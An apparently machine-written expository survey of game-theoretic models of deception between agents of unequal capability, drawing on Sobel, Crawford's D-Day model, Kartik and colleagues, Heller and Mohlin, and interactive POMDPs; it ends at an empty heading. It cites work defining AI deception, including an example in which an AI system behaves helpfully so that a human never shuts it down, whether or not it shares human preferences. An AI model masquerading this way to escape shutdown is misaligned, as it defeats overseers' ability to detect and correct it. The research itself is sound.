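# Deception between agents of unequal capability in strategic interaction

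## Deception, capability, type and intention

Game theorists call a situation strategic when what each party gains depends on what the others choose. Sales, auctions, negotiations and wars are all strategic, and in each, one party can sometimes gain by making another believe something false. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have tried to define this kind of deception precisely. They usually start with two parties who reason equally well and differ only in what they know. The analysis changes when one party also reasons, learns or bargains better than the other.

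A woman lists a used laptop on an online marketplace. After three years of using it, she knows whether the battery is sound or failing. The buyer sees some photographs and the text of the listing. If he pays, she is supposed to post the laptop, but she could keep both it and the money. Each is the other's *counterparty*, the other side of the transaction. A counterparty can be a person, a firm or a program. If the seller handed the listing and the haggling over to software, she would be its *principal*, the person or firm on whose behalf an agent acts, and the gain or loss would still be hers.

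### Lies and deception

The model in *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) fits the laptop sale closely. A sender learns a fact about the world (the state of the battery), sends a message (the listing) and takes an action (what the seller does about posting). A receiver sees the message but not the action, and makes a decision (whether to buy and at what price).

Sobel defines a *lie* as a message whose accepted meaning rules out what the sender believes to be the case. "The battery is sound" is a lie if the seller believes that it is failing. If she thinks it is sound and is wrong, she is mistaken but not lying. "The laptop switches on" is true but not the whole truth. The definition doesn't refer to the buyer or to what the seller hopes he will think. Philosophers have often defined lying more narrowly and required an intention to deceive. Sobel cites a study in which Coleman and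 Kay wrote eight stories, one for every combination of three features (the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, the speaker means to deceive), and asked people which stories contained lies. All three features affected the answers, and the speaker's belief had the largest effect. Ordinary usage therefore seems closer to Sobel's definition, though it doesn't settle how lying should be defined.

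*Deception*, in general terms, means intentionally causing another agent to hold a false belief. Sobel makes this precise by comparing messages: a message is deceptive if the sender had another one available that would have left the receiver closer to the truth. Write θ for the true state and μ(· | m) for the receiver's beliefs after message m. Then m is deceptive if there is some other message n, one that leaves θ possible in the receiver's eyes, such that

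μ(· | m) = p μ(· | n) + (1 − p) ρ

where p is at least 0 and less than 1, and ρ is a set of beliefs that gives the truth no chance at all. In words, the beliefs after m are the beliefs after n, diluted with something certainly false. With only two states, sound and failing, this reduces to asking whether another message would have led the buyer to put a higher probability on the truth.

The listing is therefore judged against what the seller could have written, not against what the buyer believed beforehand. A listing that informs the buyer can still be deceptive if the seller could have written a fuller one. It also follows that no sender can deceive a receiver who ignores messages, because every message leaves him with the same beliefs.

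Lying and deception can each occur without the other. If all sellers write "like new" and all buyers know it, the phrase is false in most listings but misleads nobody. This is puffery, a lie without deception. In *Deceived while Rational*, Crawford (2019) illustrates deception without a lie using an episode from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*. The defeated general Cao Cao must flee by either an easy main road or the awful Huarong Road. His pursuer Kongming lies in ambush along the Huarong Road and lights campfires that show his true position. Cao Cao assumes that the fires are a trick, takes the Huarong Road, and Kongming catches him. Similarly, a seller whose laptop has a bad battery can mislead buyers by keeping it plugged in for a week and then truthfully writing "I used it all last week without trouble".

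A definition for software has to get by without looking inside anyone's head. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, work with causal games, which are games drawn as graphs of what influences what. In their definition, one agent deceives another about a proposition when

- it intentionally causes the other's decision,
- the other falsely believes the proposition, and
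- it does not believe the proposition itself.

Belief and intention are both defined by behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that it was false. An agent intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another, meaning it would be willing to switch if the outcome were guaranteed either way.

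Their worked example has a signaller who is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and who either defends or retreats in front of a possible attacker. The attacker wants to attack only the weak. The signaller gets 2 for escaping attack and 1 more for doing what suits her strength, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. Suppose the attacker attacks whenever he sees a retreat. A weak signaller then gets 1 if she retreats and 2 if she defends, so she defends. Since nine in ten defenders are strong, the attacker does best to leave all defenders alone. When the signaller is weak, he is acting as though she were strong, which is a false belief by the behavioural test. She also meant to cause his restraint, because if he had been bound to hold off regardless, she would have retreated and got 3. All the conditions hold, although nobody has said anything. A *masquerade* is acting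 as another type of player would, so that others mistake you for that type.

Sobel's definition gives the same result in this example, provided that a retreat would have made the attacker think weakness more likely. The two definitions differ when beliefs change but decisions do not. If a misleading listing makes the buyer somewhat more confident in the battery, but he would have paid the same price anyway, the seller has deceived him under Sobel's definition but not under the causal one.

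Deception does not always harm the buyer. Sobel calls a message *damaging* when another available message would have led the receiver to a decision that was better for the receiver. A doctor who withholds the details of a terminal diagnosis may deceive a patient without damaging him. Regulators tend to care about damaging deception. Under the US Federal Trade Commission's 1983 guidelines, a practice is deceptive only if it misleads a consumer who acts reasonably and has a material effect on him. Sobel observes that a "reasonable" consumer could be *credulous*, taking messages at face value, or fully rational, and that what counts as deception depends on which the regulator has in mind.

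### Information gaps and capability gaps

The seller knows about the battery and the buyer does not. This is an information gap that a single fact would close, and a photograph of the battery report would supply it. Suppose the seller has also sold four hundred laptops and can tell how buyers read a listing. She knows that they take "recently serviced" to mean a new battery, and that hardly any of them ask. The buyer has no comparable understanding of how sellers choose their words. This is a *capability gap*, a difference between two agents in reasoning, learning or negotiating skill.

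The gaps can run in opposite directions. A professional dealer who buys from a student knows less about this particular machine and much more about bargaining. A capability gap widens the range of false beliefs that the stronger party could produce if she wanted to, including through true statements, but it does not amount to deception. An experienced seller may use her understanding of buyers to write an exceptionally clear listing, and a good negotiator can get a better price without anyone believing anything false.

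### Type and intention

Game theory's standard way of handling what players do not know about each other is to treat each player as one of several possible *types*. Harsanyi (1967) developed this method in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* for players who are unsure of one another's payoffs, available strategies or knowledge. Econlib describes a type as a possible set of preferences together with the probabilities that the player assigns to the other players' types. An impartial "nature" draws the types at the start and each player learns only his own, after which the uncertainty can be treated as ordinary probability. Later authors use the term freely. In *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, by Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), a type might represent whether the sender is malicious or benign, which preferences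 she has, or whether some event that only she can observe has happened. In online commerce, it can also represent whether the counterparty is a person or a machine.

A receiver learns about types from messages by Bayes' rule. If p(θ) is the share of senders of type θ, and σ(m | θ) is how often that type sends message m, then the probability of θ given m is

μ(θ | m) = σ(m | θ) p(θ) / Σ σ(m | θ′) p(θ′)

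with the sum running over all the types θ′. Take a hundred laptops, of which eighty have sound batteries and twenty have failing ones. Every seller of a sound machine writes "battery sound". Half of the other sellers write it too, and the rest leave it out. The buyer who reads the phrase is looking at one of ninety listings, ten of which are lies, so the probability of a failing battery is 10/90, or about 11 per cent. It was 20 per cent before he read anything. Had he found no such phrase, he could have been certain that the battery was failing.

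The buyer in this example makes no mistake, since his 11 per cent is correct across all the listings he might have opened. Yet each of the ten lying sellers has deceived him in Sobel's sense, because she could have raised his probability on the truth from 11 per cent to 100 by leaving the phrase out. Sobel uses the same pattern, in which one type always sends a message and the other sometimes sends it, to show that lying and deception can both survive among fully rational players.

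If the buyer could observe the type directly, this particular deception would be pointless. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022) prove a version of this in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*. Their definition compares what the target does in the actual game with what the target would do in the same game after observing the hidden variable, without referring to beliefs or intentions. An agent has an incentive to deceive only if it has an incentive to signal something about that variable, and no agent has an incentive to signal what the target already observes. In their example, a human can shut down an AI system that may or may not share human preferences. The system always helps, whether or not it shares them, and the human never shuts it down. If the human could observe whether the system shares human preferences, its helpfulness would no longer influence the human's decision.

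The theorem covers only the observed variable. Suppose the marketplace has verified the seller's identity and an engineer has certified the battery. The buyer now knows the seller's type, meaning the fixed private facts about her, but not whether she will post the laptop. That depends on her *intention*, what she plans to do in the interaction, and the same seller with the same laptop may plan to ship it or to keep it. Similarly, in 1944 the German command knew the Allies were its enemy but had to guess whether they would land at Calais or in Normandy.

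A modeller can turn any intention into a type by definition, which is a fair objection to separating the two. If one seller is called a "shipper" and another a "keeper", the uncertainty is about types again. Modellers do exactly this, and a type such as "malicious" is already close to an intention. The method works well when the plan is a settled trait of the player, but badly when the plan depends on what the player expects the other side to do. Suppose the buyer can pay for insured delivery, which makes cheating costly for the seller. If she is certain to ship, he will not insure. If he is certain not to insure, she will keep the laptop. If she is certain to keep it, he will insure, and she will then do better to ship. No pair of predictable plans is stable, so in equilibrium both players randomise. The buyer can then know everything about the seller's preferences and information and still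 know only the odds of what she will do.

Statements about intention also fit awkwardly into a definition of lying based on facts. Sobel's example is a promise to deliver a product by Friday, which refers to a future act. He suggests that the accepted meaning of a message could refer to outcomes as well as states of the world. The seller then lies if she writes "I will post it on Friday" while planning not to. If she means it on Wednesday and changes her mind on Thursday, she breaks her promise without having lied. A buyer who receives no laptop cannot tell the two cases apart.

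### Why equilibrium players are hard to fool

Most of what a seller writes in a listing is *cheap talk*, meaning messages that are free to send and don't bind the sender. In standard theory, cheap talk between opponents has very little influence. Suppose the seller always wants the buyer to guess wrong. If her message carried any information, he would use it to make a better decision, which would be worse for her, so she would do better to make it uninformative. He can work this out, so he ignores her. Pawlick and colleagues similarly find that when the sender always gains from a wrong guess, no equilibrium exists in which the types send different messages and so reveal themselves.

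Buyers and sellers are rarely pure opponents, since both would like a good laptop to change hands. Crawford describes a result for such mixed cases that he and Sobel published in 1982. The sender is deliberately vague and reveals only a range that contains the truth, such as "good condition". The sender can convey more information when the two sides' preferences are closer. When their preferences are far enough apart, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which the messages convey no information.

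Deception in Sobel's sense can occur in equilibrium, as the ten lying sellers show, and poker players bluff one another rationally. Some economists reserve the word for beliefs that are wrong given how the other side actually plays, which makes deception incompatible with equilibrium by definition. This seems to be largely a dispute about a word, since both camps accept that a player in equilibrium has the right odds, so sellers may fool him in particular cases but not on average.

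That protection rests on a strong assumption. In equilibrium, each player chooses well given his beliefs about the others' strategies, and those beliefs are correct. As Crawford stresses, the correctness of the beliefs is by far the stronger requirement. The laptop buyer reached 11 per cent only because he knew that half of the sellers with failing batteries lie. If he thought that only one in ten did, the same formula would give him a little over 2 per cent. If a sound machine is worth $500 to him and a failing one $200, he would then pay up to about $493 for a listing that deserves about $467. He has calculated correctly from a wrong belief about sellers, so he can't tell that he is overpaying. A seller who knows what buyers like him assume can count on the extra $26. A capability gap removes the assumption that each side knows how the other plays, which is what protected the buyer.

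People do seem to fall short of equilibrium play. Crawford reviews an experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer in which a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and reported a number to a receiver, whose choice then determined both players' payoffs. In one treatment their preferences were so far apart that only babbling equilibria existed. Receivers still acted on the messages, and trusted them more than the senders' behaviour warranted. Crawford allows that almost anyone can learn to play an equilibrium with enough repetition in a stable setting, so the worry is mainly about new settings, which one-off purchases from strangers usually are. In *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (2003), Crawford had earlier modelled interactions between rational players and others whose strategic reasoning is limited.

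### Theory of mind and depth of reasoning

Deceiving an audience requires some idea of how it will take the message, whereas lying requires only a language. Psychologists and economists call the ability to model another agent's beliefs, wants and plans *theory of mind*. This ability comes in degrees, and one common measure of it is *depth of reasoning*, the number of steps of "I think that you think" that an agent can carry out. Papers also call this measure depth of mentalising or theory-of-mind level.

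Crawford's account of the same experiment shows how one step of reasoning can change the outcome. Suppose the laptop's condition is a number from 1 to 5 and the seller wants the buyer to think it is one point better than it is. A credulous buyer accepts the stated number, so a seller who expects credulity adds one. A buyer who expects that subtracts one, a seller who expects the subtraction adds two, and the pattern continues. If the laptop is a 2 and the seller adds two, she writes 4. A buyer who subtracts one reads it as 3, which is what she wanted, even though he believed he was being careful. But an extra step does not always help the buyer. If he subtracts two when the seller has added only one, he takes the same laptop for a 1 and may turn down a fair offer. Cao Cao was wary too, and Crawford suggests that he reasoned one level below Kongming. None of these players is irrational, since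 each responds sensibly to what he believes about the other side, but those beliefs stop a step or so short. The fully *sophisticated* player works out how all the others will respond, including the credulous ones.

A buyer who suspects that a laptop seller reasons better than he does is unlikely to close that gap before the listing expires, but he can try to find out about the seller's type and intention. Type includes whether the seller is a person or a program, occasional or practised, and whether the seller has a sound laptop or a failing one. Intention includes whether the seller will post the laptop once he has paid, and what the seller wants the listing to make him believe.

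## Models of lying to a mix of credulous and sophisticated players

A seller may know that some buyers believe what they read and others discount it, but she rarely knows how well the next buyer reasons, and she has to write one listing for all of them. Crawford's 2003 model includes this kind of mixture. It deals with lies about intentions, and its running example is D-Day. The Allies could land at Calais or in Normandy, and beforehand they placed a fake invasion army in the Thames Estuary to suggest Calais.

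### The landing game

The sender (the Allies) attacks either Normandy or Calais, and the receiver (the Germans) defends one of them. An attack on a defended place gains nothing. A surprise attack is worth 1 to the sender at Normandy and a at Calais, where a is greater than 1 because an unexpected landing would have been easier there. The receiver loses whatever the sender gains.

| Sender's gain | Receiver defends Normandy | Receiver defends Calais |
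|---|---|---|
| Sender attacks Calais | a | 0 |
| Sender attacks Normandy | 0 | 1 |

Before the two sides choose, the sender announces "Calais" or "Normandy". The announcement doesn't bind her or directly affect either side's payoff. If both sides are fully rational and know it, the receiver ignores the announcement, as with any cheap talk between opponents, and both sides randomise. The sender attacks Calais with probability 1/(1 + a), the receiver defends Normandy with the same probability, and the sender gains a/(1 + a) on average. With a = 1.4, the value in Crawford's numerical example, the probability is 42 per cent and the average gain is 0.58.

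An earlier model by Hendricks and McAfee explained the feint by assuming that it ties up real forces. The attacker divides them between the two places, and the defender sees a noisy signal of the division. Crawford objected that faking an army takes few resources compared with moving one. The earlier model also treated the two places alike, so it couldn't explain why the Allies didn't feint at Normandy and attack Calais, where success was worth more.

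Crawford instead adds players, whom he calls Mortals, who reason in a small, fixed number of steps. The simplest sender tells the truth, and the simplest receiver believes her. A sender who reasons one step further lies because she expects to be believed, and a receiver who does so does the opposite of what the message suggests because he expects a lie. However many steps they take, Mortal senders are either liars or truth-tellers, and Mortal receivers are either believers or inverters. All the Mortal senders attack Calais, since a sender who expects her message to work goes for the larger prize.

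The sophisticated players know what share of the population belongs to each group, but they can't see which group a particular counterparty is in. They therefore choose their best response to the whole mixture, including other sophisticated players.

### When sophisticated players exploit the others

Suppose that out of a hundred senders 60 are liars, 20 are truth-tellers and 20 are sophisticated, and that out of a hundred receivers 45 are believers, 15 are inverters and 40 are sophisticated. (The numbers are an illustration, chosen to fall within the ranges that Crawford considers plausible.)

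Believers outnumber inverters, so a sophisticated sender wants to fool the believers. She can announce Normandy and attack Calais, which wins 1.4 from each believer. Believers make up 45 per cent of receivers, so she averages 0.63. Or she can announce Calais and attack Normandy, which wins only 1 from each believer but also 1 from each sophisticated receiver who defends Calais. If all the sophisticated receivers defend Calais, she averages 0.85.

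A sophisticated receiver who hears "Calais" could be facing any of the 20 truth-tellers, who will attack Calais, or any of the 20 sophisticated senders, who will attack Normandy. He would lose 20 × 1.4 = 28 to the truth-tellers by defending Normandy, but only 20 × 1 = 20 to the sophisticated senders by defending Calais, so he defends Calais. If he hears "Normandy", he knows he is facing a liar, and he again defends Calais. The sophisticated sender therefore feints at Calais and lands in Normandy, as the Allies did.

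The sophisticated receiver loses to the sophisticated sender without holding any false belief. He knows that half the senders who announce Calais will attack Normandy, and he accepts that loss because the alternative is worse. Crawford writes that in this regime rational players exploit the boundedly rational ones but "are not themselves fooled". In the model, the sophisticated sender settles for the smaller prize because sophisticated receivers always guard the larger one.

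Two conditions support this equilibrium when believers outnumber inverters. Write r_b and r_i for the shares of believers and inverters among receivers, and s_s and s_t for the shares of sophisticated players and truth-tellers among senders. The feint at Calais is the better one for the sender if

a r_b + r_i < 1

and the sophisticated receiver goes on defending Calais if

s_s < a s_t

Crawford works these out for a = 1.4, assuming three believers to every inverter and three liars to every truth-teller. Believers must then make up less than 58 per cent of receivers, and sophisticated players less than 26 per cent of senders.

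If believers exceed 58 per cent, the sophisticated sender does better to announce Normandy and attack Calais, because she gains more from beating the believers at Calais than from beating everyone she could beat in Normandy. Sophisticated receivers still defend Calais and lose nothing. Crawford thinks this range may be less realistic.

### When sophisticated play protects everyone

Now suppose that 80 per cent of each side is sophisticated. Of every 100 senders, another 15 are liars and 5 are truth-tellers. Of every 100 receivers, another 15 are believers and 5 are inverters. If all the sophisticated senders feinted at Calais as before, a sophisticated receiver who heard "Calais" would face 80 of them and only 5 truth-tellers, so he would defend Normandy and the feint would fail. No predictable plan works for the sophisticated players on either side, so they randomise.

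In one solution, sophisticated senders announce Calais a quarter of the time and attack it 27 per cent of the time, whatever they have announced. Of every 100 senders, 25 announce Calais, and about 10.4 of those (5 truth-tellers and 5.4 sophisticated senders) attack it, or 42 per cent. The other 75 announce Normandy, and 31.25 of them attack Calais, which is also 42 per cent. The announcement therefore gives no information about the attack, and a believer does no worse than anyone else. Sophisticated receivers offset the believers and inverters by defending Normandy 46 per cent of the time after "Calais" and 33 per cent of the time after "Normandy". Receivers as a whole then defend Normandy 42 per cent of the time after either message, so a liar gains no more than a truth-teller.

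The average payoffs in the two illustrations, from Crawford's formulas, are as follows.

| Player | Few sophisticated senders | Sophisticated players in the majority on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated sender | +0.85 | +0.58 |
| Liar | +0.63 | +0.58 |
| Truth-teller | +0.21 | +0.58 |
| Sophisticated receiver | −0.20 | −0.58 |
| Inverter | −0.28 | −0.58 |
| Believer | −1.04 | −0.58 |

The believer's expected loss falls by almost half, although he reasons no better than before. Sophisticated receivers do worse in the second population because fewer of the senders they meet are predictable.

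According to Crawford's list of equilibria, the fully mixed regime requires believers to make up less than 1/(1 + a) of receivers, or 42 per cent here, and s_s, the share of sophisticated senders, to exceed a × s_t. The second condition seems too weak for complete protection. Mortal senders never attack Normandy, so a receiver who always defends Calais loses at most s_s on average. He would accept an average loss of 0.58 only if at least 58 per cent of senders were sophisticated. With three believers to every inverter, the first condition means that at least 44 per cent of receivers are sophisticated. Crawford also describes hybrid equilibria between the two regimes, in which sophisticated players keep a smaller advantage.

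A receiver in this game would gain a lot from knowing the sender's type. If he could recognise a Mortal sender, he would know that she was going to attack Calais, because her intention follows from her type, and he would lose nothing. Recognising a sophisticated sender helps less, because her intention depends on what she expects him to do. If she knows that he has recognised her and that he is sophisticated too, they are playing the original game, and he loses 0.58 on average.

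### One price for every buyer

Sophisticated buyers can protect credulous ones without any randomising. Suppose an item is worth 100 or 20 with equal chance, and every seller says "100" and has to post one price. A share q of buyers is credulous and will pay up to 100. The rest are sophisticated. They learn nothing from a claim that every seller makes, so they will pay up to the average value, 60.

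At a price of 100, only the credulous buy, so the seller earns an average of 100q per potential buyer, where q is the credulous share. At 60, everyone buys and she earns 60. Any price in between sells only to the credulous, for less than they would pay. She therefore does better charging 100 only if q exceeds 0.6. Below that share, she charges 60 to keep the sophisticated buyers. The lie still deceives the half of the credulous who receive an item worth 20 believing it is worth 100, but on average the credulous pay what the item is worth. Above that share, they overpay by 40 on average.

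This protection weakens if the item costs the seller something to supply. With a cost of 20, she compares 80q with 40, and the threshold falls to 0.5. With a cost of 50, she compares 50q with 10, so the higher price is more profitable once more than 20 per cent of buyers are credulous.

The protection that a single price can give credulous buyers disappears if the seller can quote each buyer a separate price and can tell who is credulous. She then charges the credulous 100 and the others 60, whatever the share of each group. Credulous buyers are therefore more exposed when they haggle in private than when they face a price tag. In this example, the harm comes from the stronger party knowing the weaker party's type.

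### Inflated language

Sophisticated players do not always protect credulous ones. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, study a sender who informs a market and cares only about the market's average response. Their main example is a financial analyst. The sender's messages are about what it knows, rather than what it will do, as in Crawford's 2003 model.

Let x be the number of shares that each investor ought to buy, which only the analyst knows. She wants the average investor to buy b more than that, perhaps because her bank is seeking business from the company. She announces a number m. A share q of investors is credulous and buys m. The sophisticated investors know how much analysts exaggerate, so they work backwards from m to x and buy x. The average purchase is what the analyst wants when

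q m + (1 − q) x = x + b

which gives m = x + b/q.

Suppose the right purchase is 10 shares and the analyst wants an average of 12. If half the investors are credulous, she announces 14. If only a tenth are, she announces 30, and the credulous investors buy three times as much as they should. Both announcements produce the average she wants. As the credulous fraction q approaches zero, the exaggeration grows without limit, and so do the losses of the few who believe it.

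This is the reverse of the posted-price result because sophisticated players affect the sender differently in the two models. The seller loses a sale when a buyer refuses to pay 100. If an investor sees through the analyst and buys the right amount, the analyst can fully offset this by exaggerating more to the others. She always wants investors to buy an average of b more than the right amount, so the fewer credulous investors there are, the more each of them has to overbuy.

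Partial skepticism doesn't protect receivers either. Kartik and colleagues allow for partly naive receivers, who suspect exaggeration but misjudge its size. If the naive investors all subtract 10 from whatever the analyst says, she adds another 10 and they buy the same number of shares as before.

Sophisticated receivers benefit when some other receivers are credulous, because they can then recover x exactly, instead of the vague range that cheap talk gives a fully rational audience. Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, likewise find that an audience with some naive members receives inflated language and takes biased actions, but that the messages contain more precise information than they would with a fully strategic audience.

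Full revelation requires that the sender can always say something higher, but many real scales have a top. Crawford's 2019 lecture describes Henry Blodget, a Merrill Lynch analyst who rated shares from 1 (buy) to 5 (sell) and gave no internet stock a 4 or 5 during the bubble of 1999 to 2001. He kept one company at his original favourable rating while its price fell from $22.69 to between $3 and $5, and disparaged it in private emails to colleagues. An investor who knew about the exaggeration could discount such a rating, but couldn't tell the good companies from the bad ones that shared it. Kartik finds the same pattern in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, where some senders with different information all send the same highest messages, however large the cost of lying.

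Costs of lying can inflate language even when every receiver is sophisticated. The cost might be a legal penalty, the work of fabricating evidence or a bad conscience. In the worked example by Kartik and colleagues, the sender pays k(m − x)² for a message m when the truth is x, and x can't be below zero. The equilibrium message then satisfies

m′(x) · k · (m(x) − x) = b

where m′(x) is how fast the message rises with the truth. The sender is honest when x is zero. The exaggeration grows with x towards a ceiling of b/k, so doubling the penalty halves the ceiling. Receivers subtract the exaggeration and nobody ends up with a false belief, but the sender can't simply stop, because receivers would take an honest report for an exaggerated account of something worse. These are lies without deception, and the sender pays for them.

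Kartik and colleagues conclude that a rule forcing banks to separate research from investment banking would protect credulous investors. In the standard model, a bank whose research arm has a conflict of interest mainly hurts itself, because investors trust it less, so it has reason to separate the two voluntarily. If some investors are credulous, the bank profits from the conflict and may keep it. Sophisticated investors could decode the research with or without the rule.

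### Deception that evolves

The models so far fix the shares of credulous and sophisticated players, but *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) lets them change. In its model, people from a large population meet at random in pairs and play a game. Each person's type consists of preferences, which need not match the material payoffs, and a level of cognitive sophistication. Level 1 carries no deduction from the person's payoff, and higher levels carry larger deductions. Types with higher payoffs after the deduction become more common through inheritance or imitation.

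When two people with different levels of capability meet, the more capable one deceives the other with some probability. The deceiver sees the victim's preferences and chooses what the victim will believe about the deceiver's intended action. The victim then does whatever seems best given that belief. If the deception fails, or if both people have the same level, each sees the other's preferences and they play an equilibrium.

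Heller and Mohlin ask when an efficient outcome, one that maximises the two players' combined payoff, can be stable, meaning that a small group of newcomers can't do better than the existing population. Let g be the most that a player could gain by departing from the efficient action while the other sticks to it. Let k_n be the cost of level n, and p_n the probability that someone of level n deceives someone of level 1. The effective cost of deception is the smallest value of k_n/p_n over all levels above 1. The efficient outcome is stable if and only if

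g ≤ min k_n / p_n

The result holds for games in which no two outcomes tie and each player has some action that keeps the other below the efficient payoff.

Consider a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Defecting on a cooperator therefore gains a player 2. Suppose that only level 2 is worth considering, and that being level 2 lowers a player's payoff by 1.5 and lets the player deceive a level-1 player 60 per cent of the time. A level-2 player then gives up 1.5/0.6 = 2.5 for each successful deception, which is more than the deception gains, so cooperation is stable. If level 2 lowered the payoff by only 0.9, the player would give up 1.5 per successful deception, deceivers would thrive and cooperation would collapse. The model would then have no stable state. Heller and Mohlin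 conjecture that such a population would cycle between a state in which nearly everyone is naive and one with a mixture of levels.

In the stable case everyone is at level 1. They cooperate with one another and punish anyone whose visible preferences show that he would defect, so the only way to profit from defection is to deceive. Nobody deceives, because it takes too many resources, and nobody puts resources into being harder to deceive.

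The result depends on players seeing each other's preferences when no one is deceiving them. Heller and Mohlin also analyze a version in which an undeceived player sometimes fails to see the other's type. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is then never stable, even if these failures are rare and however costly deception is.

Games of pure conflict can support a lasting mixture of levels. In one Rock-Paper-Scissors example, a level-2 player always wins 1 from a level-1 player, and players of the same level break even on average. Being at level 2 reduces a player's payoff by 1, and higher levels reduce it by too much to be worthwhile. If a tenth of the population is at level 1, those players lose to the other nine-tenths and average −0.9. The level-2 players win 0.1 on average, which also leaves them at −0.9 after the reduction. If everyone were at level 1, the average would be zero.

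### Where the credulous come from

One possible objection to these models is that they produce deception only because they include gullible players. Kartik and colleagues acknowledge that both their model and Crawford's obtain deception fairly directly from players who do not reason their way to equilibrium. Such a model needs an explanation of why those players exist and why they don't learn.

In his 2019 lecture *Deceived while Rational?*, Crawford suggests that people who hear a message, even from an enemy, first try to understand its literal meaning and only then consider why the speaker might have sent it. Their reasoning therefore starts from the assumption that the sender is truthful or the receiver believes her, and moves only a few steps from there. They keep some of that initial trust unless they reason all the way to equilibrium, which few people do in an unfamiliar situation.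 Crawford describes the evidence for this starting point as limited.

People can also be gullible when nobody has said anything. Crawford describes a betting game that Brocas and colleagues used in experiments. There are three equally likely states, A, B and C. The first player learns only whether the state is C, and the second learns only whether it is A. If both agree to bet, they receive the amounts below. Otherwise, each gets 10.

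| | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| Second player | 0 | 30 | 5 |

A second player who knows that the state is not A sees an even chance of 30 or 5, an average of 17.5, so betting looks attractive. But he would refuse to bet in state A, where he gets 0. The first player can work this out, so when she knows that the state is A or B, she expects him to bet only in B, where she would get 5, and she refuses. She accepts only in C, where he gets 5, so he should refuse too, and nobody should bet. About half the subjects bet anyway. The second player's mistake is to accept the offer without asking when the other side would want to make it. A buyer who accepts a surprisingly cheap laptop may be making the same mistake.

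D-Day happened only once, so the players could not learn from repeating it. Crawford points out that a sophisticated player in his model needs only simple facts about how people respond to messages, which she could learn from many loosely similar conflicts. Learning is difficult for credulous players because deceivers can keep changing the story. Heller and Mohlin defend their strong form of deception by arguing that each would-be deceiver tells a different story, so no victim hears enough similar ones to learn how often they are false. This argument is more convincing for elaborate frauds than for stock phrases such as "like new", which buyers meet hundreds of times.

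Credulity can also survive because believers lose little by it. In Crawford's exploitative equilibria the sophisticated earn more, so he expects their share to grow. But once the population is in or near the mixed regime, everyone in the same role earns about the same, and there is no further pressure on believers to change. If q is below 0.6, the posted-price buyer likewise pays 60 whether or not he believes the seller, so seeing through the lie would save him nothing. If reasoning takes effort, as it does in Heller and Mohlin's model, he is better off not reasoning.

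The stronger party may also make others more credulous. In the working paper *Cheap Talk and Advertising with Naive Receivers* (Zhou 2022), the sender can pay to make a receiver more likely to believe her, as an advertiser might by designing a more persuasive advertisement. If receivers can observe how much persuasion she has bought, they can benefit from it, and full revelation becomes possible. If they can't, less information gets through and full revelation is impossible.

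Kartik and colleagues add that, when the sender faces a single receiver, their analysis requires only that she thinks the receiver might be credulous, even if she is wrong. Their model and Crawford's otherwise assume that sophisticated players know the true shares of credulous and sophisticated players, which is a strong assumption about strangers. In the posted-price example, a seller who thinks that 70 per cent of buyers are credulous when only half are will charge 100 and earn 50 per buyer instead of 60. A seller who could tell how a particular buyer reasons would not have to rely on averages.

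## Models in which one agent reasons a step deeper

Crawford's sophisticated players know the mix of players they might meet but nothing about the particular one they face. Computer scientists have studied players who instead simulate a particular player's beliefs and goals, and how those beliefs will change after each move. In the models below, players draw conclusions from each other's actions rather than from messages, so the stronger player deceives by choosing what the weaker one sees.

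### Planning through another agent's beliefs

These models use the *interactive partially observable Markov decision process* (I-POMDP), which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011) developed in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*. It extends the POMDP, an older method for a single agent that can't observe the state of the world directly. In a POMDP, the agent assigns a probability to each possible state, revises the probabilities by Bayes' rule after each observation, and chooses actions based on their expected immediate and future payoffs.

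In the standard example, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. The agent's payoff is 10 for opening the prize door, −100 for opening the tiger's door and −1 for listening. When it listens, it hears a growl from the tiger's door 85 per cent of the time and from the other door otherwise. After one growl from the left, the agent is 85 per cent sure that the tiger is there. Opening the right-hand door then has an expected payoff of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so the agent does better to listen again. A second growl from the left raises the probability to 97 per cent and the expected payoff of opening the right-hand door to about 6.7.

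Now suppose a second agent is also playing, and the tiger moves to a random door whenever anyone opens one. The older method has to treat the second agent as noise. If there is a 20 per cent chance each turn that some door opens, two growls from the left leave the agent only 95 per cent sure the tiger is there, because it may have moved between them. An agent that models the other player can work out that a player who has heard one growl would lose by opening a door and will therefore keep listening. It can then conclude that the tiger hasn't moved and give the second growl full weight.

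The interactive framework makes this possible by adding the counterparty to the things that the agent is uncertain about. Each state now combines the physical facts with a possible type of counterparty, and a type includes its beliefs as well as its payoffs, its available actions and what it can observe. After each move, the agent

1. works out what each possible type would have done,
2. raises the probability of the types that would have done what it saw,
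3. works out what the counterparty saw and how that changed its beliefs, and
4. chooses its next action, allowing for how the counterparty will interpret it.

When an agent is uncertain only about the other agent's fixed characteristics, the second step is the laptop buyer's calculation with an action in place of the listing.

The fourth step makes deception possible. In *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) separate an action's immediate effect on the agent's own payoff from its gradual effect, in which the action changes the counterparty's beliefs, and so its plan and what it does in later rounds. An agent that takes the gradual effect into account usually reveals what it knows when the two sides share a goal. When their interests conflict, it can gain by planting a false belief.

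Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that no agent can read or rewrite another's beliefs directly, so an agent can change what another believes only by changing what the other observes.

### Why a shallower agent cannot represent a deeper one

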